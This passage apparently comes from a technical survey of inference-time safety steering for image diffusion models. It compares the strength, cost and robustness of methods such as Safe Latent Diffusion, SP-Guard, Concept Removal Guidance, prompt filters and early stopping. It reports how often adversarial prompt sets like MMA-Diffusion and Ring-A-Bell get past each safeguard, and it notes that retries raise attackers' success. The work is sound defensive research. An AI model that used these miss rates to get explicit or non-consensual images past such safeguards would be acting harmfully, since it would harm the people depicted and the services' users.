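A hosted service runs the sampler on its own machines, so its users cannot skip steering. The service could instead run a checkpoint with the concept erased, which would add no computation per picture. But an erased checkpoint has a single strength, such as the 1, 3 or 10 that ESD's designers tried, for every user and every picture. With steering, the sampler takes the strength and the list of unwanted concepts as inputs, so one set of weights can serve users with different needs, and a change to either input takes effect with the next request.

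Suppose a film actor complains that users are making pictures of her. With weight erasure, the service would have to produce new weights, check that the model still generates everything else properly, and replace the checkpoint on every machine. With safety guidance, the service adds her name to the unsafe description. This works only if the denoiser associates her name with her face, but without that association it couldn't generate her from her name either.

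### Four strengths for the same weights

Different users may want different strengths for the same concept. Schramowski and colleagues compare an artist with a child. The Weak setting of Safe Latent Diffusion may remove nudity from clearly pornographic pictures but leave it in an oil painting of a nude, which would suit only the artist. Medium tends to put a nude figure in something like a bikini, and Strong and Max add progressively more clothing, up to something like a dress. Weak also removes superficial splashes of blood, but removing severe injuries takes a stronger setting.

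A service could store a setting with each account and pass it to the sampler along with the prompt. The table gives the parameters of the four settings and their results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The second-to-last column is the share of pictures that classifiers flagged when Schramowski and colleagues made ten pictures from each of their 4,703 user-written prompts. The FID is computed on pictures made from ordinary captions, and lower values are better.

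| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale | Threshold | Share of momentum added | Inappropriate pictures | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Max | 0 | 5000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9% | 18.76 |

These figures favor Max for an operator who has already accepted Strong, since it lowers the share of inappropriate pictures by another four points and adds only 0.48 to the FID, but *SP-Guard* (Yu and Moon, 2025) found a much larger increase in FID with the same four settings on the same model. Its FID was 19.36 without steering and rose to 20.65, 22.51, 25.83 and 33.85 as the settings got stronger. Only the increases can be compared, because the two tests have different starting points. In *SP-Guard*, moving from Strong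 to Max added 8 points to the FID and, on the user-written prompts, lowered the share of flagged pictures only from 11.6% to 10.0%. A large increase in FID is consistent with Max's parameters, since Max has no warm-up and its threshold lets the safety term act almost everywhere in the picture.

People noticed less damage than the FID suggests. For each setting, Schramowski and colleagues made 2,000 pairs of pictures from a standard set of test prompts, with one picture in each pair steered. Three paid raters judged each pair. Across the settings, they preferred the steered picture or were indifferent in 62% to 64% of judgements on quality and 59% to 61% on how well it matched the caption. If raters had no overall preference and were indifferent a quarter of the time, the figure would be 62.5%, so the study is better evidence that steering did no visible harm than that it improved pictures.

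The same setting protects better against some kinds of content than others. At Strong, classifiers still flagged 20% of pictures from the "shocking" prompts and 17% from the violent ones, compared with 9% from the sexual ones. A service whose main concern is violence may therefore need a higher setting than one whose main concern is nudity.

An average also doesn't show what a persistent user can find. Schramowski and colleagues estimated the worst result for someone who tried 25 of the prompts and generated ten pictures from each. They expected 96% of the pictures from the worst prompt to be inappropriate without steering, 72% at Strong and 60% at Max. The classifiers' false alarms inflate these estimates, and the researchers assume that most of the pictures still flagged at Max were harmless. They still advise services for children to add an image filter after generation.

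Users of a hosted service usually cannot see the concept list or the strength. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could use similar techniques for censorship, and urge anyone who deploys theirs to state what it suppresses. This advice matters more when the settings can change between requests, because a user who gets a different picture from the same prompt cannot tell whether the service changed its settings or the sampler drew different random noise.

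### Letting the sampler choose the strength

A setting attached to an account applies the same strength to all of that user's prompts. Yu and Moon found one prompt that became safe at Medium and another that needed Max, while some prompts gave unsafe pictures even at Max. They attribute the failures at Max to the cap on safety guidance's factor m, which never exceeds 1 however dangerous the prompt. The high threshold at Max spreads the correction over most of the picture, so the picture can change a great deal and still be unsafe.

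The SP-Guard method estimates how dangerous each prompt is during generation. For the first 10 of 50 steps, the sampler uses ordinary guidance and compares p − n, the change the prompt makes to the prediction, with u − n, the change the unsafe concept makes. The cosine similarity of the two is close to 1 when the prompt pushes the picture the same way as the concept. For each concept on the list, the sampler averages the similarity over these ten steps, and the highest average becomes the prompt's risk score, r.

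After that, the sampler subtracts m × (u − n), as safety guidance does, but with

m = h × r × M

Here the values of h are fixed in advance. It is 4 just after the tenth step and drops to 1 later, because strong guidance near the end can leave visible flaws and the prompt mostly influences the early steps. If r is negative, the sampler uses 0 instead.

M is a mask that decides where the correction applies. It is 0 except at the tenth of positions where u − n is largest, whether positive or negative. At those positions it lies between 1 and 2, depending on how closely the two directions agree at that location in the picture. (The published formula uses the absolute value of the agreement, so a location where the prompt pushes directly away from the concept would also get a 2. This is probably a slip, since Yu and Moon want the strongest correction where the prediction contains unsafe signals.)

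With a risk score of 0.5 and a mask value of 1.6, m is 4 × 0.5 × 1.6 = 3.2, more than three times the maximum under safety guidance. With a risk score of 0.05, m at the same position is 0.32. The mask always selects a tenth of the positions, even when the picture contains nothing unsafe, so only a low risk score keeps a harmless prompt's image from changing.

The table compares SP-Guard with the four fixed settings, using Yu and Moon's measurements. The unsafe rates are averages over four classifiers. LPIPS measures how different a picture looks from the one the unsteered model makes, with 0 meaning identical. The LPIPS values here are for the user-written prompts.

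| Method | Unsafe, user-written prompts | Unsafe, Ring-A-Bell attack | LPIPS | FID, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.2% | 78.5% | – | 19.36 |
| Weak | 19.5% | 74.7% | 0.17 | 20.65 |
| Medium | 15.3% | 68.0% | 0.34 | 22.51 |
| Strong | 11.6% | 52.7% | 0.45 | 25.83 |
| Max | 10.0% | 33.8% | 0.56 | 33.85 |
| SP-Guard | 11.2% | 25.5% | 0.39 | 20.78 |

SP-Guard was about as safe as Strong on the user-written prompts, with an FID close to that of Weak. Max was safer on those prompts and on two other sets of attack prompts, so SP-Guard's main advantage is that it damages ordinary pictures far less. Yu and Moon add that the risk score lets operators and users see when and why the sampler intervened.

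Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, recalculate the strength at every step. Their measure of how much of the concept is present compares two distances:

evidence = |p − n|² − |p − u|²

The evidence is positive when the prediction with the prompt lies closer to the unsafe concept's prediction than to the one without a prompt. The sampler multiplies it by k/2, where k is a constant, and adds a weighted sum of the evidence from earlier steps. If the total is no higher than a threshold τ, the sampler leaves the prediction alone. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change to p that would bring the total down to τ. That change is to subtract w × (u − n), where

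w = (total − τ) / (k × |u − n|²)

Suppose each prediction has only two numbers, with n = (0, 0), u = (2, 0) and p = (3, 1), and k and τ are both 2. Ignoring earlier steps, the evidence is 10 − 2 = 8. This is 6 above the threshold τ, so w is 6 / (2 × 4) = 0.75. The new prediction is (3 − 0.75 × 2, 1) = (1.5, 1), and its evidence is 2, exactly at the threshold. A harmless prompt with p = (0, 2) has evidence of 4 − 8 = −4, which is below the threshold, so the sampler leaves the prediction unchanged.

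In practice, Choi and colleagues multiply w by another constant, 1.8 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, because they found that this removed concepts more reliably. In the example, the extra factor moves the prediction to (0.3, 1), well past the threshold.

The rule still works when p is almost the same as u, as it is for the prompts that make a negative prompt collapse. If p equals u, τ is 0, and there is no earlier evidence, then w is one half. Multiplying w by 1.8 gives 0.9, which moves the prediction nine-tenths of the way from the concept's prediction to the neutral one.

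On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Concept Removal Guidance lowered the success rate of P4D, an attack that searches for prompts that produce nudity, from 85.4% to 2.6%. It also changed pictures from ordinary captions less than other methods did, with an FID of 36.05 compared with 51.74 for a negative prompt and 62.59 for safety guidance at Max. Choi and colleagues measured FID against the original model's pictures, so these values are not comparable with those in the tables above. When the method suppressed Van Gogh's style, 30 people attributed 25.9% of the pictures meant to be in that style to him, down from 83.7%, and recognised the other four artists slightly more often than before.

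An operator can strengthen the method by lowering τ or by raising the constant that multiplies w. Lowering τ from 45 to 0 cut the success rate of another attack, MMA-Diffusion, from 21.4% to 7.9%, but raised the FID from 31.16 to 52.05. Raising the multiplier from 1.4 to 2.2 cut the same attack's success rate from 41.7% to 8.3% and raised the FID only from 32.47 to 40.43. The multiplier applies only once the threshold is crossed, so it has little effect on harmless pictures. It is therefore the better first choice for an operator who wants more safety for a particular account.

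These settings do not carry over between models. Choi and colleagues used a threshold of 30 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 75 for SDXL, but for Stable Diffusion 3 they used 0 and raised k from 16 to 1,024. The results also depend on the phrases that describe the concept. When the researchers replaced their chosen terms with eight keywords from a chatbot, the success rate of the MMA-Diffusion attack rose from 16.4% to 27.1%.

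Each concept also needs its own score. When Choi and colleagues guarded only against violence, the P4D attack still produced nudity 83.4% of the time. Guarding against both concepts lowered that rate to 4.6%, but the FID rose to 43.15 and each picture took longer.

### What each method costs to run

Concept Removal Guidance needs three denoiser runs per step, one more than ordinary guidance, because its score uses the same three predictions as safety guidance.

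Choi and colleagues timed several methods on one graphics processor. Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 3.20 seconds per picture with ordinary guidance and 4.80 seconds with their method. Guarding against a second concept raised the time to 6.42 seconds. Each concept added about 1.6 seconds, half the original time, as expected from one more run per step. At that rate, a list of ten separately scored concepts would take about 19 seconds per picture. Safety guidance avoids this growth by putting all its terms into one description, but it then cannot use a different strength for each term.

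The table gives the time per picture as a multiple of the time without the method. The figures for a negative prompt, SAFREE, Concept Removal Guidance and TraSCE come from Choi and colleagues. The others are ratios of timings published by Yoon, Cywiński, Na and their colleagues, who used different hardware and numbers of steps, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Extra work | Time per picture |
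|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | None | 1.0 |
| SAeUron | A small autoencoder after one block of the denoiser | 1.1 |
| Safety guidance | One more denoiser run per step | About 1.4 |
| SAFREE | Filtering the embedding, and comparing image features under both embeddings | 1.5 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | One more denoiser run per step | 1.5 |
| Safe Text Embedding Guidance | A detector, and gradients back through the denoiser | 1.5 to 3.2 |
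| TraSCE | One more prediction, and gradients to adjust the latent | 3.6 |

Embedding projection adds very little computation by itself. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 77 text vectors of 768 numbers each, so projecting all of them takes about 45 million multiplications, once per prompt. The denoiser has 860 million parameters, each used at least once per run, and it runs twice per step, or 100 times for a 50-step picture. SAFREE adds as much computation as a third run per step because of its "re-attention" component. An operator who used only the projection would save nearly all of that added time but lose whatever protection re-attention provides.

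Activation steering also takes little extra compute in principle. CASteer adds a dot product and a subtraction per patch after each cross-attention layer, much less work than another run of the denoiser. SAeUron's small overhead on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is consistent with this, but its overhead was much larger on the distilled model SDXL-Turbo.

In methods that check the unfinished picture, calculating gradients takes the most computation. TraSCE took 11.59 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 25.12 on SDXL, while SDXL without steering took 6.01. Safe Text Embedding Guidance also uses more memory, so a service can process fewer pictures at once on the same card.

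A service that makes a million pictures a day at 3.20 seconds each uses about 890 hours of processor time. Concept Removal Guidance would add about 440 hours a day and TraSCE about 2,330, even if almost every request were harmless.

Checking the prompt first could reduce this extra computation. SP-Guard has its risk score after ten steps, and if the score is zero or less, the safety term will stay at zero, so the sampler could skip the third denoiser run in each of the other 40 steps. With one concept, such a prompt would take 110 denoiser runs, compared with 150 for full safety guidance and 100 for no steering. Yu and Moon do not propose this shortcut. They accept that SP-Guard slows generation and suggest general methods for speeding up diffusion models. Concept Removal Guidance cannot use this shortcut, because it needs the unsafe concept's prediction at every step to decide whether to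 intervene.

### Distilled models

Many services prefer distilled models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and FLUX Schnell, which produce a picture in one to four steps. Developers train them to match the guided output of a slower teacher model, so guidance is "baked" into the weights, as Ziv and Sharif put it. The sampler runs the denoiser once per step with the prompt and uses the result directly.

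Safety guidance triples the denoising work of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, from 4 model runs to 12, because each step needs two more runs, one without a prompt and one with the unsafe concept. The total is still small compared with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which takes 28 steps of two runs each, or 56 runs, and 84 with safety guidance. But a service that chose Turbo to save computation would lose a large part of the saving.

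A four-step schedule is also too short for the recommended warm-up of at least 5 steps, and it gives momentum almost no time to build up. Of the four settings, only Max, which has no warm-up, would fit. SP-Guard wouldn't fit either, because it spends its first 10 steps just estimating the risk.

A more serious problem is that the extra predictions may be poor, because training never directly adjusts these models' prediction without a prompt. Ziv and Sharif measured the effect on the difference between the predictions with and without the word "nudity", which is the same quantity as u − n in safety guidance. They added noise to 1,000 real pictures and compared the difference in each distilled model with that in a full-length model of the same family.

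| Distilled model | Compared with | Cosine similarity of the two directions | Length, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.30 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| FLUX Schnell | FLUX Dev | 0.07 | 2 to 5 |
| FLUX SCFM | FLUX Dev | 0.64 | About 1.4 |

Ziv and Sharif made FLUX SCFM themselves, with a lighter form of distillation, to have a FLUX model whose teacher they knew. The developer of FLUX Schnell has not disclosed that model's teacher, which may partly explain the very low similarity to FLUX Dev.

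Built-in guidance seems to cause much of the extra length. FLUX Dev takes the guidance scale as an input, and raising it from 1.0 to 3.5 made the difference 3.6 times as long. A sampler could avoid this by calculating the concept's direction at a scale of 1, but not with FLUX Schnell or Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, which do not accept a scale.

These measurements come from weight erasure, so applying them to steering is an inference. A distilled model's direction might still work for that model even if it differs from the teacher's. But the safety scale, threshold and strength that an operator tuned on the teacher would no longer have the same effect, and a correction several times too large could spoil the image.

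Methods that do not compare the denoiser's predictions should transfer more easily to distilled models, as Safe Text Embedding Guidance did to LCM. But a four-step model gives any method that evaluates the unfinished picture few chances to correct a mistake.

### Faster models are also less safe

A service that switches to a distilled model may need more protection than before. Ziv and Sharif ran 1,000 explicit prompts through two pairs of models, each an original and its distilled version, and checked the pictures with NudeNet. The share with exposed nudity rose from 24.3% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to 32.3% for its distilled version, Turbo, and from 25.6% for FLUX Dev to 32.8% for FLUX SCFM. With five attempts at each prompt, the share of prompts that gave at least one such picture rose from 52.4% to 58.7% for the first pair and from 55.7% to 63.9% for the second. FLUX Schnell, another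 distilled model, had a slightly lower share than FLUX Dev, at 23.5%, but it may have been distilled from a different model.

Running fewer steps had a similar but smaller effect. When FLUX Dev used 16 steps instead of 50, the share of nude pictures rose from 25.6% to 28.1%. The step count therefore also affects safety, and an operator might change it just to save money.

Weight erasure was also weaker on the distilled models. ESD left nudity in 8.2% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 15.0% of those from Turbo. EraseAnything, a method designed for newer models, left it in 14.8% of pictures from Large and 29.9% of those from Turbo, where it had almost no effect.

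Ziv and Sharif found that training for speed and training for erasure move the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, not opposite ones. The distorted concept direction offers a better explanation, since ESD uses it as its training target. Distilled models are also more fragile. A small change to the latent or the weights altered Turbo's predictions about twice as much as Large's, and FLUX Schnell's four to five times as much as FLUX Dev's. The fragility was greatest when the picture was still mostly noise, which is where a short schedule takes most of ESD's training examples. Ziv and Sharif say their diagnosis still lacks a full causal explanation.

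The proposed remedy, DICE, edits a model after distillation without needing the teacher. It keeps ESD's training target but takes its examples evenly from all noise levels, by generating a clean picture of the concept and mixing it with random noise. It also reduces the model's attention to the concept's words and penalises drift from the distilled model's original predictions. On FLUX Schnell, DICE reduced the share of nude pictures from 23.5% to 4.6%, while none of the four earlier methods got below 16.1%. On Turbo, the share fell to 3.2%. A score that predicts human preferences dropped only slightly on ordinary prompts.

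DICE may be less effective than the NudeNet results suggest, because a second detector, the filter from early versions of Stable Diffusion, still flagged 26.9% of its FLUX Schnell images and 43.1% of its Turbo images. Ring-A-Bell's attack prompts also succeeded 31.9% of the time against DICE on FLUX Schnell, though this was less than half their success rate against the best earlier method.

DICE trains a low-rank adapter, which a developer can merge into the checkpoint without slowing generation. A host could also keep the adapter separate and load it only for accounts that need it, which would restore some control over each request without running the denoiser a second or third time. Intermediate strengths are less certain, because a model this sensitive to small weight changes may not respond smoothly to an adapter applied at half strength.

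## How well does steering hold against users who can only send prompts?

Users who want a forbidden picture from a hosted service have to find a prompt that produces it despite the steering. To measure how often this happens, researchers run published sets of hostile prompts through the protected model. A detector, usually NudeNet, estimates how likely each picture is to show nudity. The attack success rate is the share of pictures that score above a fixed threshold.

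The threshold affects the result. *Decoupled Safety Control* used 0.6, while Jain and colleagues used 0.45 for most of their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A picture that scored 0.5 would count as a success only at the 0.45 threshold.

### A controller for existing steering methods

Safety guidance and SAFREE use a single description of the unwanted concept to define what to avoid, measure how much of it is present, and set the direction and duration of the correction. This can work when a prompt is plainly explicit. When a picture mixes harmful and harmless content, the correction may be too weak to remove the harmful content or so strong that it damages the rest.

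*Decoupled Safety Control* keeps the existing method and adds a controller that makes these decisions separately at every step. With safety guidance, the controller needs no extra denoiser runs, because it uses the three predictions the method already computes: n with no prompt, p with the user's prompt and u with the unsafe description. The controller treats p − u as evidence about the concept and p − n as evidence of what the user asked for. With SAFREE, the prediction from the filtered embedding replaces u.

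The controller chooses between a full correction, a balanced correction that protects the harmless content, and no correction beyond what the existing method applies. It scores the two corrections on four measures:

- **Pressure:** how closely the correction lines up with the evidence about the concept.
- **Compatibility:** how closely the content to keep lines up with what the user asked for.
- **Overlap:** how much the correction would cut into the content to keep.
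- **Coverage:** how much of the picture the correction would affect.

A correction qualifies if its compatibility is at least 0.80 (on a scale where 0.5 means unrelated), its overlap is at most 0.56 and its coverage is at least 8%. The controller applies the qualifying correction with the highest pressure, or adds nothing if neither qualifies.

Suppose the proposed correction is (1, 2) and the direction to keep is (1, 0). Their overlap, measured as the cosine of the angle between them, is 0.45, which is within the limit. The balanced option then removes 0.45 / 0.56, or 80%, of the overlapping part. This leaves (0.2, 2), so the correction still acts fully on the second number but only slightly on the first.

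The controller scales its correction to roughly the size of the existing method's. After step 36 of a 50-step run, it gradually reduces the correction, to 15% of its strength near the end. The researchers fixed all these settings on separate prompts before testing.

The table gives attack success rates for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with one picture per prompt. Like ESD, RECE erases concepts by changing the model's weights, but it computes the changes with a formula instead of training. The FID values are for pictures generated from ordinary captions, and lower is better.

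| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell (79 prompts) | UnlearnDiff (116) | MMA-Diffusion (1,000) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.04 |
| ESD | 45.6% | 42.2% | 62.8% | 27.38 |
| RECE | 17.7% | 28.4% | 65.1% | 33.94 |
| Safety guidance | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.47 |
| Safety guidance + controller | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 32.68 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.29 |
| SAFREE + controller | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 20.95 |

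MMA-Diffusion, whose prompts avoid explicit wording, was the hardest set for every safeguard. Safety guidance alone barely helped there, and neither weight-erasure method did better than SAFREE. On the two smaller sets, RECE beat both steering methods when they ran without the controller. With the controller, both steering methods had lower rates than either weight-erasure method on all three sets. Weight erasure was therefore not clearly stronger than steering, although the comparison included only two erasure methods, from 2023 and 2024.

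Small differences on the smaller sets are unreliable. On Ring-A-Bell, 2.5% is two pictures out of 79, and the 5.1% for SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow, an earlier add-on for the same steering methods, is four. The MMA-Diffusion results are more reliable. SAFREE's rate there was 42.3% with Safety-Guided Flow and 16.7% with the controller (95% confidence interval 14.5% to 19.0%).

Human judgement supports the MMA-Diffusion result. Five PhD students labelled all 1,000 pictures from each version without knowing which method had made them. They judged 13.1% unsafe for SAFREE with the controller and 47.9% for SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow. NudeNet had missed some of Safety-Guided Flow's failures, so the automatic scores understated the controller's advantage.

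The gains were smaller for other kinds of content. On prompts covering seven categories, including hate, self-harm and violence, the average share of pictures classified as inappropriate by an automated classifier was 15.3% for SAFREE and 8.8% with the controller. Human raters judged the shares to be 13.0% and 10.7%.

On Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model, SAFREE alone improved only modestly on the unprotected model. Adding the controller to SAFREE cut the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell from 27.8% to 3.8%, or from 22 pictures to three. The controller added 0.158 seconds, about 3%, to the 4.938 seconds SAFREE took per picture.

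No code accompanies the paper, so another team would have to rebuild the controller to check these results. The paper's ablation suggests that a partial copy would do much worse. Replacing any one of the controller's five stages with SAFREE's default behaviour raised the rate on MMA-Diffusion from 16.7% to between 39.4% and 49.2%.

### The same safeguards in other tests

Other teams have tested the older safeguards with prompts from the same source and found very different rates. In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran several of them on Stable Diffusion 1.4, as Jain and colleagues did. The table gives success rates on MMA-Diffusion prompts, with a range where a team tested several settings of safety guidance.

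| Safeguard | *Decoupled Safety Control* | Jain and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.7% | – |
| ESD | 62.8% | 12.7% | 51.1% |
| RECE | 65.1% | 13.3% | – |
| Safety guidance | 88.1% | 52.1–65.7% | 84.8–90.7% |
| SAFREE | 60.1% | 36.4% | – |

The teams' results agree for the unprotected model but not for the safeguards. ESD's rate is five times as high in one test as in another. Jain and colleagues used the lower threshold and flagged any of six exposed body parts, which should have raised their rates, so the threshold cannot explain the difference. Qi and colleagues made three pictures per prompt, but even if they counted a prompt as unsafe when any one picture was, that could raise 12.7% only to about 33%, not 51%. The teams may have used different versions of the edited checkpoints or of NudeNet.

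Jain and colleagues also report that they could not reproduce the full table of results in SAFREE's original paper, so they reran the method themselves. They add that some earlier studies used different versions of the Ring-A-Bell and P4D prompts from those now available.

In the larger comparison by Jain and colleagues, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, two weight-erasure methods blocked more hostile prompts than steering did. AdvUnlearn, which trains the edit against hostile prompts, let through none of the MMA-Diffusion prompts, and MACE let through 0.5%. Jain and colleagues' own steering method, TraSCE, let through 16.6%, and they had no reason to favour weight erasure over it. Both erasure methods kept FID close to the original model's (18.77 and 16.80, compared with 16.71), though their pictures matched the captions less well than TraSCE's did. For a host that can replace its checkpoint, steering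 may therefore not give the best protection against hostile prompts.

The methods ranked differently on FLUX Dev. Using prompts collected by Schramowski and colleagues, Jain and colleagues counted 605 NudeNet detections with no safeguard and 10 with TraSCE. Weight erasures left between 173 and 521, including 506 for ESD and 256 for MACE. TraSCE raised FID only slightly, from 20.41 to 21.41, but lengthened generation from 29.6 to 47.6 seconds. On the Ring-A-Bell prompts, it cut the attack success rate from about 82% to between 3% and 9%.

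Hostile prompts also transfer unevenly between models. The MMA-Diffusion prompts succeeded 95.7% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 11.8% on an unprotected FLUX Dev. A low rate on a newer model may mean the prompts are out of date, so test results also need to include the unprotected model's rate.

### Prompts that adapt to the defence

A fixed set of prompts measures how a safeguard handles published attacks. P4D's prompts, for example, targeted ESD and safety guidance. Newer methods are tested on the same prompts, even though those prompts weren't chosen to defeat them. A real attacker can study the protected service's responses and look for prompts that work against it.

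Qi and colleagues tested SafeGuider, their own system for screening and rewriting prompts, against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked. Of the original P4D prompts, 0.46% got past the system and produced an explicit picture. The most successful adapted attack raised this to 1.84%. Prompts changed to pass the check had usually lost the content that made the picture explicit. This is better evidence than a fixed set of prompts can give, but Qi and colleagues were attacking a system they had built, and an outsider might find an approach they overlooked.

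SafeGuider's result does not carry over to steering, because SafeGuider judges the prompt before generation. *Decoupled Safety Control* reports results only for fixed prompts and notes that people may probe and get around safety mechanisms in practice, so its 16.7% is best read as a lower bound on what a persistent attacker could achieve without other controls.

### Stopping a request early

A host can also use the denoiser's predictions to decide whether to finish a picture. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, stop suspicious requests at step 15 of 50. Their method relies on classifier-free guidance, which already runs the denoiser with and without the prompt. At steps 5, 10 and 15, it compares the two runs by subtracting their internal vectors at one middle layer, which shows what the prompt changes inside the network.

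The method summarises each channel of this difference with two numbers, its average and its root mean square. A channel with the values +3 and −3 has an average of 0 but a root mean square of 3, so the root mean square captures effects that cancel out in the average. Using both, the method detected 94.5% of unsafe requests, compared with 85.9% using only the average and 82.6% using only the root mean square.

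A linear classifier turns the numbers from all three steps into a risk score. Li and colleagues trained one classifier for each model and concept on 144 examples of the concept and 256 harmless ones, with no attack prompts. They set the score threshold using a separate set of 200 harmless prompts. Generation stops if a request's score exceeds the threshold and otherwise continues unchanged.

The new method was compared with six others on five models, with each method's threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of harmless prompts. Its average detection rate for unsafe requests ranged from 92.4% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to 95.8% on Z-Image, a newer model from the Tongyi-MAI group. A classifier that read only the prompt detected 25%. The new method's lowest rate was 78.4%, on MMA-Diffusion prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. These rates count hostile requests whether or not they would have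 produced an unsafe picture, so a 5% miss rate is not the same as a 5% attack success rate.

Stopping early reduced the time spent on a blocked request by 61% to 72%, for example from 62.4 to 23.5 seconds on Z-Image. Steering usually adds computation to every request, whereas early stopping saves computation on the requests it blocks.

False alarms are a larger concern. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are hostile, a detector with a 94% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate blocks 94 hostile requests and 495 harmless ones, so about five out of six blocked requests are harmless. The operator can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but will then miss more hostile requests. Li and colleagues adapted the detector with 200 harmless prompts written to resemble unsafe ones. On prompts of that kind, its false alarm rate was then 5.3% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% on Stable Diffusion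 3.5 Medium.

A service could reduce the harm by steering flagged requests instead of stopping them. Most requests would not be flagged, so they would not need the extra computation. Li and colleagues tested only stopping. Their method needs both runs of the denoiser, so it would not suit distilled models that run it only once.

### Filters before and after generation

Prompt filters and steering tend to fail on different prompts. Qi and colleagues tested filters from 2024 on two kinds of hostile prompt: naturally worded sexual prompts from the collection by Schramowski and colleagues, and prompts from MMA-Diffusion, which often look like random fragments of text. The last column is the share of ordinary captions each filter blocked.

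| Filter | Natural prompts missed | MMA-Diffusion prompts missed | Ordinary captions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.0% | 30.3% | 1.0% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 82.0% | 15.5% | 0.2% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 85.0% | 13.0% | 1.3% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 25.0% | 3.4% | 35.1% |
| GuardT2I | 25.5% | 17.7% | 47.7% |
| Stable Diffusion's image filter | 40.3% | 53.1% | 0.6% |

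The three commercial filters caught most of the MMA-Diffusion prompts but missed most of the natural prompts, which seldom name what they produce. In the same study, safety guidance at its Max preset, by contrast, did better on the natural prompts, failing on 49% of them and on 85% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts. A host that uses both can therefore block many requests that would get past one of them.

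If a prompt filter missed 15.5% of a set and steering with the controller failed on 16.7%, and the failures were independent, 2.6% of the prompts would get past both. The real figure would probably be higher, since a prompt that defeats one safeguard may be more likely to defeat another, so an operator has to measure the combination directly.

The two open-source text classifiers, NSFW Text Classifier and GuardT2I, missed fewer natural prompts than the commercial services but blocked between a third and a half of ordinary captions, which few services could accept. An image filter blocked very few ordinary captions. Because it checks the generated image, it can catch unsafe pictures that the prompt and the steering did not reveal as unsafe, but it still missed about half of the MMA-Diffusion cases.

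### Rewriting a request or refusing it

SafeGuider uses a small classifier to judge a prompt from the vector of its end token, where CLIP's text encoder gathers the meaning of the whole prompt. If the classifier considers the prompt unsafe, SafeGuider removes words until the remaining text scores at least 0.8 for safety while staying similar enough to the original. The model then generates an image from the remaining text, so the user gets a result instead of a refusal.

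Refusing the prompts that the classifier flags is safer than rewriting them. The classifier missed 5.5% of the natural prompts and 1.1% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts (though its training data included other prompts from MMA-Diffusion). A service that refused every flagged prompt would make pictures only from the prompts the classifier missed. With rewriting, every prompt produces a picture, and some explicit content survives. NudeNet's detections fell by 83.3% on the natural prompts and by 81.7% on Ring-A-Bell's, so nearly a fifth remained.

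Rewriting is better for people who phrase a request carelessly or set off a false alarm. The classifier wrongly flagged only 0.15% of one set of ordinary captions and 0.70% of another, so few people writing such captions would notice the difference. It would matter more for requests that border on forbidden content, such as medical illustrations or paintings of nudes, and ordinary captions are a poor test of those.

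Refusing a prompt also takes less computing time than steering. Screening alone added 0.04 seconds to the 65 seconds needed to generate a picture, while the complete system added about 12 seconds on average, mostly to search for words to remove. A refused prompt skips generation entirely.

A service could combine the two responses by refusing prompts with very low safety scores, rewriting borderline ones, and steering the images made from rewritten prompts, since rewriting leaves some explicit content behind. Qi and colleagues say operators can adjust SafeGuider's thresholds to suit their needs. They also applied it to FLUX, where the share of sexual Ring-A-Bell prompts that succeeded fell from 96.4% to 0.4%.

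### Limiting attempts and closing accounts

Attack success rates usually describe one picture per prompt, but a user can try again. If each attempt succeeded 16.7% of the time and attempts were independent, five would give a 60% chance of at least one success and twenty would give 97%. In practice, some prompts keep failing, so retrying helps less than this calculation suggests. In Ziv and Sharif's test of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the success rate rose from 24.3% for a single picture to 52.4% after five tries, compared with the 75% expected if attempts were independent.

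A host can reduce this risk by limiting how many pictures an account can make from similar prompts, or by slowing or closing an account after several flagged requests. When most flags are false alarms, a single flag is weak evidence of bad intent, but repeated flags are much stronger evidence. At the detection and false alarm rates above, ten hostile prompts would trigger about nine flags, while ten ordinary prompts would trigger one about half the time. An artist who often draws nudes might trigger far more flags than other ordinary users, so a person should review the account before the service closes it.

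An attacker can open new accounts, so it is important for the service to check who signs up or to charge for access. These controls work only if every request passes through the service, so a local pipeline has no equivalent.

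## What do hosted services and open releases rely on in practice?

Civitai is a website where people share image models. Visitors can download the models to run on their own machines or use them on the site to generate pictures. Civitai is therefore both a hosted service and a distributor of open weights, and it has publicly described steering its hosted generator. The other companies discussed below describe filters, human review, restricted access and filtered training data.

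### An embedding added within a day

In December 2023 the news site 404 Media reported that people were using Civitai's generator to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent, along with pictures that "could be categorized as child pornography". The quoted phrase came from material leaked from OctoML, the company that ran the models for Civitai on Amazon's servers. 404 Media's follow-up, *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, describes how the two companies responded.

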